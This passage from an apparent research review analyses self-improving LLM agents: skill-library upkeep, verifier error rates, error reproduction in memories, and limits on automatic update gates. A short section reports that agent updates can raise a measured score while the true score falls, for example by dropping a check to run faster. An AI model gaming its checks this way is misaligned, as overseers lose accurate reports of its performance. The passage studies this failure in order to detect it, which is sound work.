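Removing skills is the other main form of upkeep. In *Library Drift*, Zhang and colleagues argue that skill libraries stagnate or decline because they keep growing without any check on whether the skills help. Their system, Ratchet, uses Claude Opus 4.7 in every role, and its score on held-out Python problems rose from 0.258 to 0.584 over 100 rounds. When at least three failures share a pattern, the model follows a fixed writing guide to create a skill that should prevent similar ones. A selection step chooses at most one skill for each problem.

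Ratchet gives every skill s a contribution score,

ĉ(s) = (successes − failures) / trials,

which counts only attempts that used the skill. Once a skill has had 100 trials, the system retires it if the score is −0.10 or lower. When a new skill would take the library past its limit of 50, the system removes the active skill with the lowest score.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one part at a time and ran each version three times. The gain in the table is the average of the last ten rounds minus the average of the first ten.

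| Version | Gain | Active skills at the end | Skills retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.328 | 50 | 89 |
| Skills written but never shown to the solver | +0.002 | 42 | 15 |
| Closest skill always used | +0.077 | 42 | 69 |
| No writing guide | +0.187 | 50 | 84 |
| Retirement after 20 trials, at a score of 0 or lower | −0.019 | 2 | 51 |
| No merging of similar failure labels | +0.374 | 50 | 76 |
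| No check for failures already covered | +0.363 | 50 | 94 |
| Limit of 100 skills | +0.317 | 100 | 55 |
| Writing guide revised every 10 rounds | +0.372 | 50 | 131 |

The table shows that the skills helped, that a good writing guide made them better, and that the agent needs to be able to decline a skill. It doesn't show whether retirement or the limit on library size helped, because every version had both, so the library never grew unchecked. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the paper, describes the result of +0.002 as what happens without a librarian, but the setup that produced it still had a librarian and never showed the solver any skills.

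Only the version that retired skills after 20 trials lost ground. All three of its runs declined slightly, but a loss this small could be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-empty library to unlucky early trials, but the scoring formula offers a simpler explanation. A skill with pass rate w scores 2w − 1, so it needs a 50% pass rate to reach zero, on problems the model solved about 30% of the time without skills. A skill that raised the pass rate from 30% to 45% would score below zero and could still be retired after 20 trials.

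The normal setting has a milder form of the same flaw because it retires any skill with a pass rate of 45% or less after 100 trials. On easier problems, it could also keep a skill that lowered the pass rate from 90% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule measures correlation, not causation. A better score would compare attempts on the same problems with and without the skill.

It is also unclear how many skills the retirement rule removed. The solver used skills about 7,200 times in a full run, so at most 72 can have reached 100 trials. Since 89 skills left the active library, the size limit must have removed some.

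### A guarantee that rules out nothing

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that the library can do only limited harm. If p₀ is the chance of solving a problem without skills, they derive

E[pass@1] ≥ E[p₀] − (τ + ε) − Cδ.

Here τ is the retirement threshold of 0.10 and C is the limit of 50 skills. The margin of error in a skill's score is ε, and δ is the chance that a score is off by more than that, which they set at 0.001. With N trials, they calculate

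ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

which is about 0.20 for 100 trials. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35. But the model solved only 0.258 of the problems to begin with, so the guaranteed minimum is below zero. An agent that failed every problem would satisfy it.

The proof also wrongly assumes that the contribution score measures a skill's gain over using no skill. Its formula for ε applies to outcomes between 0 and 1, but Ratchet counts a failure as −1, which doubles the margin of error. The guarantee also does not cover active skills with fewer than 100 trials.

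Even with a better score, retiring skills reliably would take a lot of evidence. By the same formula, reducing ε to 0.05 requires about 1,520 trials per skill, so the 7,200 uses in a full run would be enough to judge only four skills. An agent that retires skills based on their record must either wait a long time or accept many mistakes.

The extended paper also tests Ratchet with Claude Code on 150 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. The average score on 60 held-out issues rose from 0.65 to a peak of 0.87 within 20 rounds, but taking the highest of 20 noisy scores exaggerates the improvement. On the Python problems, even the version that never showed its skills peaked 0.09 above its starting score. The software issues had no such control, so the true gain is uncertain.

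### More skills or worse skills?

As a library grows, its share of bad skills may grow too, and most studies can't show which change does the harm. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) varied both. The study started with 229 human-written skills and added copies, as well as versions deliberately damaged to have outdated references, missing checks or the wrong type of output. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini then planned 185 tasks in a text-based household game. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method solved.

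| Method | 500 skills, half damaged | 2,000 skills, half damaged | 2,000 skills, 90% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ranks the skills | 53.3 | 52.4 | 49.4 |
| Keyword and similarity search | 41.1 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| Dependency graph | 42.3 | 49.0 | 42.0 |
| Model repairs skills as it works | 41.1 | 43.2 | 40.9 |

When the library quadrupled in size but the share of damaged skills stayed the same, search did worse, the graph did better, and the other two methods changed little. A higher share of damaged skills lowered three of the four scores and raised none. This suggests that a library's quality matters more than its size, except for an agent that relies on simple search.

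The evidence is weak, however. The paper describes the share of damaged skills inconsistently, and the original skills came from SkillsBench, which has little to do with household chores. Most undamaged skills in the larger libraries are copies, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a library gains new and useful skills.

Song, Pu and Zhao then tested automatic clean-up. Their program merges identical skills, retires little-used duplicates, restores missing files and adds missing checks. With a library of 200 skills, this improved the results of seven agent designs by 0 to 2.9 points, which could be chance. Their own agent, SkillOps, reached 79.5%, but so did an ordinary planner given the same detailed information about each task. The clean-up rules look for identical text, so they would miss two skills that give opposite advice in different words.

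### A memory that became worse than none

A longer run provides better evidence of decline. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol learn from 400 software tasks. At intervals, they tested each agent on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen tasks. Two of the methods mainly accumulate experience. Agent Workflow Memory saves routines from past tasks, and ReasoningBank saves written lessons. Both helped at first, but on both sets of tasks the agents eventually did worse than the same model without a memory, and this happened earlier on the unseen tasks. This is library drift as Zhang and colleagues define it, although these memories hold routines and lessons rather than skills in the strict sense.

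Song, Wu and colleagues' method, Hippo, makes eight attempts at each task and compares them before it writes a lesson. It then looks up similar lessons in the memory and discards the new one if it is a duplicate. If the new lesson overlaps or conflicts with an old one, Hippo writes a new entry that states when the advice applies, and deletes the old entry if the new one replaces it. All other entries keep their exact wording.

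After 400 tasks, Hippo had 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. It solved 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, while the better of the other two methods solved 62% and 60%. Because the methods differ in many ways, a version of Hippo that could only add entries is a more useful comparison. That version solved 72% and 66%, so upkeep added seven or eight solved tasks out of 50. The result comes from one sequence of tasks, but it is the most direct evidence that upkeep matters more as experience accumulates.

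The study doesn't establish why the other methods declined. Useful lessons may have become harder to find among hundreds of entries, or the agents may have kept following bad lessons. Removing the newest entries and checking whether the agents still solved their old tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

A second experiment, on 764 website tasks, shows that upkeep can also do great harm.

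| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Separate summary of each attempt, entries only added | 61.3% |
| Comparison of attempts, entries only added | 70.1% |
| Comparison of attempts, entries added and deleted (Hippo) | 72.9% |
| Comparison of attempts, entries repeatedly rewritten | 54.6% |

With free rewriting of its memory, the agent scored almost 10 points lower than with no memory. This fits the destructive updates that Shi and colleagues observed, where an edit for one case damaged a rule that worked for others. Better lessons helped more here than better upkeep, since comparing attempts before writing a lesson added 8.8 points and deleting and replacing entries added 2.8. The judge that helped Hippo write its lessons could see the correct answers on these tasks, so an agent in ordinary use might gain less.

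### Which upkeep is worth paying for

The costs vary widely, and the cheapest measure has the weakest support.

| Measure | Evidence that it helps | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking new entries against similar ones, then replacing or discarding | Good over 400 tasks, modest on websites | 12% more per task than eight attempts without memory |
| Giving the editor a history of earlier edits | Good, but from single runs | A stronger model as editor, which rereads old attempts |
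| Repairing a skill once the outdated assumption is known | Good for simple replacements | About 10,000 tokens per skill |
| Retiring skills by score, with a size limit | No test against a library without them | 43% more model calls and nearly three times the running time for the whole Ratchet system |
| Rule-based clean-up | Weak | Nine model calls, or about a quarter of a cent, for 2,000 skills |

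The 12% for Hippo understates the overhead for most agents. It comes from comparing two systems that both attempt every task eight times, and an agent that normally tries once would also have to make the other seven attempts. The extra calls in Ratchet include those for writing and judging skills, so retiring skills alone would take fewer.

For most libraries, replacing individual entries and recording why each one exists seems the best choice. Storing the software version each skill was written for is also sensible, so that a new release can trigger a check. Routine retirement is harder to recommend, because a rarely needed skill may take years to build a reliable track record. If an agent does retire skills, it should keep the old text, as Ratchet does, so that a skill removed by mistake can be restored.

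## How errors pass the agent's checks and spread

Agents repair or retire a bad skill only after it has made them fail some tasks. Keeping the skill out of the library would avoid those failures, so most agents check each attempt before they learn from it. The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded: a test suite, a proof checker, the environment or a model acting as judge. Checking attempts can't prevent a skill from becoming wrong when the world later changes, but it should keep out skills that were wrong from the start.

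### What a good verifier lets in

Suppose 60% of an agent's attempts are right, and its verifier passes 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 57 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so 12% of what the agent stores is wrong. More generally, let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the share of right attempts that pass, and b the share of wrong attempts that pass (the false acceptance rate). The wrong share of the library is then

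(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The share of errors in the library depends on the agent as well as the verifier. On harder tasks, where only 30% of attempts are right, the same verifier produces a library that is 33% wrong. When only 10% are right, 65% of the library is wrong. An agent that sets itself harder tasks as it improves can therefore store a growing share of errors even if its verifier gets no worse.

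Retries make the problem worse when a task is beyond the agent. A single wrong attempt has a 20% chance of passing. If the agent can make up to four attempts, as Voyager can, the chance that a wrong solution is accepted rises to 59% (1 − 0.8^4), assuming the verifier judges each attempt independently.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

Wrong records matter because agents tend to copy them, as Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver predicts a path for a car, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks from network traffic. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records of past tasks, then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 new tasks. For each new task, it saw the one to four most similar records.

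Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding to this memory. Under the strictest, they checked each attempt against the known answer, as a stand-in for careful human review. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| What the agent adds | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
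| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Based on the reported memory sizes, EHRAgent added 1,781 records but solved only about 750 tasks, so at least 58% of the new records were wrong. Its check was very weak because it relied on the agent's own signal that it had finished. For the other two agents, a separate model call judged each attempt, and by the same estimate, at least a quarter of the attempts it approved were wrong.

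Even so, EHRAgent did nearly twice as well with its mostly wrong memory as with the 100 records it started with, so a large memory with many errors can evidently be more useful than a small, accurate one. AgentDriver did worse with the records that a model had approved than with its original memory, possibly because its prompt includes only one record at a time, so nothing else in the prompt contradicts a bad one.

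Xiong and colleagues call the copying "experience-following". The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a better test with AgentDriver, they ran a second version of the agent for each storage rule, which retrieved the same past tasks but showed the correct path instead of the stored one. The versions with correct paths did better from the start. The gap then widened when the agent stored everything or relied on a model's approval, but narrowed with the strict check. After about 2,000 tasks with that check, the agent's own records were slightly more useful than the correct paths.

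They also added random noise to the paths in AgentDriver's initial memory and prevented it from storing anything new. Its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. Only the quality of the records had changed, so the agent must have been following those records.

Deleting records can also hurt an agent's performance when the verifier is unreliable. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that had often preceded poor results. When results were judged against known answers, this raised the CIC-IoT Agent's score from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model judged them, the score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model's mistakes caused useful records to be deleted. An agent in ordinary use has no answer key, so the results obtained with known answers are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

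### Wrong rules that return

Errors can spread in another way when an agent also draws general rules from its records. Suppose an agent totalling a shop's orders saves the false rule that the server has already subtracted refunds. It follows the rule in the next twenty tasks, and many of the totals pass a loose check. If someone then deletes the rule, the records of those tasks remain, and many of them show the agent ignoring refunds and apparently succeeding. When the agent next looks for lessons in its records, it may write the same rule again.

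Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of past attempts but stores no rules. For each task, the system retrieves similar attempts and either shows them to the agent directly or has the model write guidance from them. The guidance can be action patterns from successes, a broader strategy, or warnings from failures. The system chooses among these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks, and it discards the guidance after the task.

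In each of ten rounds, the agents attempted 50 training tasks and updated their memories. The researchers then froze the memories and tested the agents on held-out tasks: 134 household tasks in a text game, 100 shopping tasks and 60 school-science experiments in a simulated lab. The table gives the percentage solved after the last round, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | No memory | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Anti-Persistence |
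|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-4-Scout* | | | | | |
| Household | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Science | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next* | | | | | |
| Household | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Shopping | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Science | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| *Gemma-4-31B* | | | | | |
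| Household | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Shopping | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Science | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

The paper's title overstates the result. Agents with stored rules outperformed agents without memory in all nine comparisons, and agents with both records and rules did so in eight. But adding rules to plain records lowered the score in seven of nine cases, and the average fell from 53.5% to 49.3%. Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, which is consistent with earlier findings by Lei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues that agents benefit more from full records than from condensed lessons.

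A more direct test had the agent write guidance in every run and varied only whether it stored the result. Storing the guidance lowered Llama's score from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks and from 46.3% to 34.0% on shopping. Qwen lost 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 on shopping. This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm in these settings, especially for Llama, the weaker model. It doesn't show that faulty guidance led the agent to write more faulty guidance, because a stored rule can do the same damage just by appearing in later prompts.

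The evidence that wrong rules lead to more wrong rules comes from an audit of which rules were in the prompt when each record was made. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a rule if held-out attempts that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than attempts that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules written from records made with a flagged rule in the prompt were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. They acknowledge that this is only an association. If a rule and its successor both apply mainly to hard tasks, both will look bad even if they are correct. The audit also lacks group sizes and a usable margin of error. A better test would be to delete a wrong rule halfway through a run and see whether it returns more often from records made with it than from records made without it.

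Stored rules helped in several cases. Gemma got its best score on the science tasks with records and rules combined, although the lead over Anti-Persistence was well within the noise. In another test, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of correct and incorrect skills for 30 tasks in a simulation of everyday apps. Qwen solved 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones (about five more tasks) and 20% with the incorrect ones (about one fewer).

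The researchers also had GPT-5.5 screen new rules before an agent could store them. When rules were Qwen's only memory, screening raised its shopping score from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. Screening can improve a library of rules, but the library may still be worse than fresh guidance written for each task. Writing fresh guidance requires the agent to keep its old records and find the relevant ones, which is easy with the 500 attempts in this experiment and may be much harder with 50,000.

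### Errors that build up within a task

A wrong skill also affects every procedure that includes it. If 12% of stored skills are wrong and a new skill calls ten of them, all ten are right only 28% of the time (0.88^10), assuming independent errors. By the same arithmetic, an agent that is 98% reliable per step completes a fifty-step procedure only 36% of the time.

Checking each step helps a lot. Suppose that a verifier catches 90% of failed steps and the agent retries each of these once. The chance of getting a step right becomes

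0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.9976,

and the chance of completing all fifty rises to 89%. A less accurate verifier still helps. If it catches only 80% of failures and also sends back 5% of correct steps, the figure is about 77%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to ask how long a task can be. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that an agent completes with probability s has about

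H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 98% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 34 steps. At 99% it can manage 69, and at the 99.76% from the example above about 290. A small improvement per step, which may hardly show up on a test of short tasks, can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

The formula assumes that a mistake doesn't affect later steps, but Sinha and colleagues found that for many models it does. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. The models were given the procedure and all the information they needed. Most got the first step right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of seven models, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

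To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The models were continuing the pattern of mistakes in their history, much as Xiong's agents copied bad records from earlier tasks. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason in writing before they answer did not.

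How fast errors build up also depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter the model writes down and reads back at each step stays accurate where a running total fails. Adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total. For a skill library, this is a reason to record intermediate results explicitly and leave arithmetic to code.

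The strongest counterexample to the pessimistic arithmetic is MAKER, the system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). MAKER solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, without an error. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A separate model call handles each move and receives only the information needed for that move, so old mistakes can't accumulate in its prompt. The system samples answers until one leads every other by k votes. It discards malformed answers because formatting errors often accompany reasoning errors.

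If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.98 and an answer is accepted once it leads by three votes, an agent would complete fifty steps 99.96% of the time. With a lead of five, it would complete a million steps more than 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough for this.

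Voting works here because someone has already divided the task into tiny steps, and because no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. A bad skill can break the second condition. Suppose every call has the skill in its prompt, and the skill leads the model to the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three then lowers the chance of picking the right answer from 40% for a single call to 23%. Because voting removes random errors but makes shared ones more likely, an agent that votes on its steps should take some votes without the skill in the prompt.

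### What no automatic check can promise

A better verifier lets fewer errors through, but there is a formal limit to what any automatic check can guarantee. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a program and an update as a new program that might replace it. A gate examines both programs and must always stop and either accept or reject the update. Ideally, the gate would be sound (never accepting an update that isn't an improvement) and complete (never rejecting one that is). They proved that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for all possible programs, and checked the proof by computer.

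The proof constructs an update that does the opposite of what the gate expects. Suppose that success means printing 1, and that the current agent prints 0. The new program runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts it, it prints 0, so the gate has accepted something that is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, it prints 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. The gate is wrong either way. (A classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can refer to its own code like this.)

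A similar construction shows that a gate can fail even if it only has to find one improvement among many proposals. The result still holds if the gate makes random decisions, and hiding the gate makes the problematic update harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. Each guarantee is easy to meet alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

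The guarantees hold again if the gate limits both the running time of each update and the number of proposals. The gate can then test every proposal and find any that improves the score within the time limit. The self-referring program no longer works, because running the whole gate inside itself would exceed that limit.

But the gate now guarantees improvement only in what it measures. Moser and colleagues show that the measured score can rise in every round while the true score falls. For example, an agent might be able to solve ten tasks but take longer than the time limit on each. If each update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to solve another of the slow ones, it solves more tasks within the limit but fewer overall.

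| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The impossibility theorem has little direct relevance to today's skill libraries. Agents don't normally write skills that run their own verifier and then do the opposite, and practical tests have time limits. The theorem rules out a gate that is perfect for every possible update, but few developers were relying on one. It doesn't imply that errors are common, since a gate that makes one mistake in a million is consistent with it.

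The falling true score is more relevant because it requires only a test that misses something, not self-reference or an attempt to cheat. For example, an agent might make its skill for totalling orders faster by dropping the check for missing pages, and a test with small shops would record this as progress. An occasional test with a longer time limit and a wider range of tasks would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend the longer limit, and the same reasoning supports the wider range.

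### Testing an update before keeping it

Checking whether an attempt succeeded doesn't establish that the lesson drawn from it will help. A gate can test this by comparing the agent's results with and without the lesson on tasks that weren't used to write it. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, a system built around such a test. The agent's prompt includes a short text with a strategy, skills and step-by-step procedures. In each round, the agent attempts some practice tasks, and the same model rewrites the text. The system then scores the new text on separate validation tasks and saves it as the best version only if it scores strictly higher than the previous best. If no version improves on the agent's score without a text, the agent runs without one.

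Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with several methods that keep updates without this test. On each benchmark, all the methods used the same model, with 7 billion parameters for the household tasks and 30 billion for the rest.

| Method | Household tasks | Customer service | Shopping (score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned text | 64.6% | 41.7% | 0.429 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (no gate) | 70.7% | 36.7% | 0.136 |
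| Agent Workflow Memory (no gate) | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.460 |
| RSEA (held-out gate) | 69.3% | 40.0% | 0.437 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a page of notes as it goes, had the highest score on household tasks and by far the lowest on shopping. RSEA avoided this collapse with a validation check. On shopping, every text it wrote lowered the validation score, so it rejected them all and ran as the plain agent. Such a check may have drawbacks and isn't necessary for good results, since Agent Workflow Memory did best on two of the three tests without one.

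The comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet can't isolate the gate's effect, because the two systems also write different kinds of text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran RSEA on household tasks without the gate, choosing texts by their results on the practice tasks. The chosen text scored 100% on the practice tasks and 66.7% on new ones. With the gate, the score on new tasks was 67.3%, a difference of less than one task out of 134. The practice score greatly overstated performance on new tasks, but choosing texts by it barely lowered that performance. The team didn't repeat this test on shopping tasks, where the gate probably mattered most.

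A held-out gate guarantees only that the agent gets no worse on the validation tasks. On customer service, RSEA's best validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 over the run, but it solved 40.0% of the final test tasks, while the plain agent solved 41.7%. Chance may explain much of this. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks and five rewrites of its text make no difference. If each rewrite gets its own sample of 30 validation tasks, the best of the five will on average appear about 11 points better than it is. The more updates an agent tries, the more chance inflates the best score, so a long run needs larger validation sets or fresh ones. It also needs a final test that never influences which updates the agent keeps.

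### Work without a reliable verifier

All of these remedies depend on being able to tell success from failure, and in open-ended work that is often the hardest part. For example, an agent learning to do research has to choose a project long before any result can show whether the choice was good.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. Four researchers read each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers were strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

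The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the models were statistically close to guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both at the frontier on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

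Suppose an agent used such a judge to decide whether to replace its current research plan with each new one. If half of the new plans were better and the judge was right 60% of the time, 40% of the accepted replacements would make things worse. With a judge as good as the researchers, the figure would be 23%. Real choices would often be between plans closer in quality than the pairs in TASTE, so mistakes would be more common but would usually do less harm.

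Human judgement is an imperfect standard too. Baig and colleagues estimated that agreement between researchers was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Discussion and keeping only confident preferences raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with clear score differences raised it further. Some of the initial disagreement came from misreading a proposal, but some was about whether a technique would work, which nobody could know without trying it.

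*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) also found that models have difficulty with judgement when making choices that come up during long tasks. The 14 models it tested averaged about 51% on both kinds of research choice, and 58% and 36% on the two kinds of engineering choice.

Anthropic avoided the problem in an August 2026 project by giving automated researchers a narrower job. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to reduce one alignment failure in a model, trained the model for about half an hour and measured the result on a benchmark. They could improve their methods over many rounds without anyone judging the ideas. This works for failures that people already know how to measure, and only as far as the benchmark captures what they care about. An agent that chooses its own goals will eventually choose some for which no such benchmark exists.

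## Where new tasks come from

An agent learns only from the tasks it gets. People can supply them, as users of coding assistants do and benchmark designers did in most experiments so far. Tasks can also come from an environment with a limited number of things to do, such as Minecraft, which has a fixed set of items. Or the agent can prompt a language model to propose a new, feasible task, as Voyager does. People's requests tend to repeat, and a finite environment runs out of new tasks. A model could in principle keep inventing tasks forever, so open-ended learning depends on how well the model invents them.

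### How OMNI-EPIC invents a task

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which language models invent and check tasks for a simulated robot. The language models are fixed, but the robot's controller is a small network that learns by reinforcement learning.

The system keeps an archive of solved and failed tasks, which starts with three short task descriptions. To invent a task, it picks an archived one at random, retrieves the most similar ones and gives them all to a language model. The model describes a task that should be new, interesting and learnable. Another model call turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the scene, controls any moving parts, rewards progress and sets when an attempt ends. If the code doesn't run, the system gives the model the error message and up to five tries to fix it.

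Before the robot trains on a task, another model call compares it with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting. If the task passes, the robot starts from the controller for the most similar task it has already solved. A function that the model wrote along with the scene then checks for success. If the robot fails, the model can change the reward or simplify the scene, and if that doesn't help, the system records the task as failed. In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the model proposed a bridge with both. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box.

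Faldor and colleagues prompt a model to judge whether a task is interesting, in the sense of being novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. The model relies on the meanings of these words it learned from human writing, not on a formula. Faldor and colleagues chose this approach because systems that optimised a numerical definition had tended to exploit its flaws. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar check, in which a model compares each new family of tasks with the three closest in the archive.

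Checking a new task against a few neighbours can miss repetition across the whole archive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a thousand ideas can each count as novel and still follow a handful of templates. OMNI-EPIC's longest run has a cluster of tasks in which the robot fetches an object and brings it back, whether outdoors, through connected rooms or between two levels. The descriptions don't make clear how much the robot would have to learn that is new for each task. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes the same problem in generated questions, which can look different while exercising the same skill.

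Removing either the archive or the preference for novelty made the tasks less varied. But the long runs of 200 tasks didn't train the robot and counted every task as one it could solve. In shorter runs with training, the number of solved and interesting tasks kept rising for as long as the team had the resources to continue. The run the team shows in detail has only 16 solved tasks, and a language model decided which ones counted as interesting. The success check also agreed with people only 72.7% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed model can produce a couple of hundred varied tasks, but it is too short to rule out a plateau.

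### A plateau without a fault

Learning can slow down even if every part of an agent works perfectly. Suppose users send an agent 500 types of task, all equally common and in random order, and the agent masters each type the first time it sees it. After n tasks, the expected share of types it has seen is

1 − (499/500)^n,

which is 63% after 500 tasks and 95% after 1,500. The first 100 tasks include about 91 new types. The 100 tasks after the 1,500th include four or five. An observer who counted new skills would see learning slow by 95%, although the agent is as good at learning as it ever was.

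Real tasks are less evenly spread across types, which makes the score flatten sooner. If 100 of the 500 types make up 80% of the requests, the agent will have seen only 37% of the types after 500 tasks, but those types account for 83% of future requests, so its score has little room left to rise.

The same pattern may explain a result that Fan, Di and colleagues (2026) report in *Resource2Skill*. They built skill libraries for spreadsheets, slides, web pages, music production and other creative software, mostly from tutorial videos, code, articles and sample files. They gave GPT-5.4 increasingly large parts of each library and tested it on the same 80 assignments per domain. Scores rose with library size in every domain but flattened near 200 skills. The first 200 skills added between 3.1 points (music production) and 14.2 points (spreadsheets), while expanding from 400 skills to the full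 library added at most 0.8 points.

This could be a limit of the agent, which may be unable to find or use more than a certain number of skills. It could equally be that the eighty assignments require a limited number of procedures, so once the library has most of them, adding skills no longer improves results. The sweep can't distinguish these explanations because the assignments never changed.

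Another experiment in the same study helps to distinguish them. The agent started with a library of 891 skills and could add up to 100 more by searching online for tutorials. The additions raised its score from 65.4% to 66.1% on the standard assignments, and from 41.2% to 62.8% on assignments chosen because the library didn't cover them. An agent that had reached the limit of what it could use would not have gained 21.6 points from a slightly larger library. The comparison favours the new skills, since the system had access to these assignments when it searched for them, but it still makes coverage the better explanation for the flat curve.

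Both scores ended up in the low to mid sixties, which coverage doesn't explain. The shortfall probably has more to do with the model's ability, the software tools or the grading model's strictness. A library can therefore stop helping because it already covers the test, even when the agent is still far from a perfect score.

### How often models repeat themselves

An agent that invents its own tasks should be able to avoid running out of them, but only if the tasks keep changing. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B choose its own tasks over many runs. The agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that check for square and perfect numbers. These are standard programming exercises, which the model had presumably seen many times in training.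 *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that a model without outside guidance draws on its most probable outputs and so tends to generate tidy, familiar tasks.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) measured the repetition more carefully. The researchers asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each, then sorted every idea by field, the need it meets and type of product. Of the 810 possible combinations, people's ideas covered 208 and GPT-4o's covered 89.

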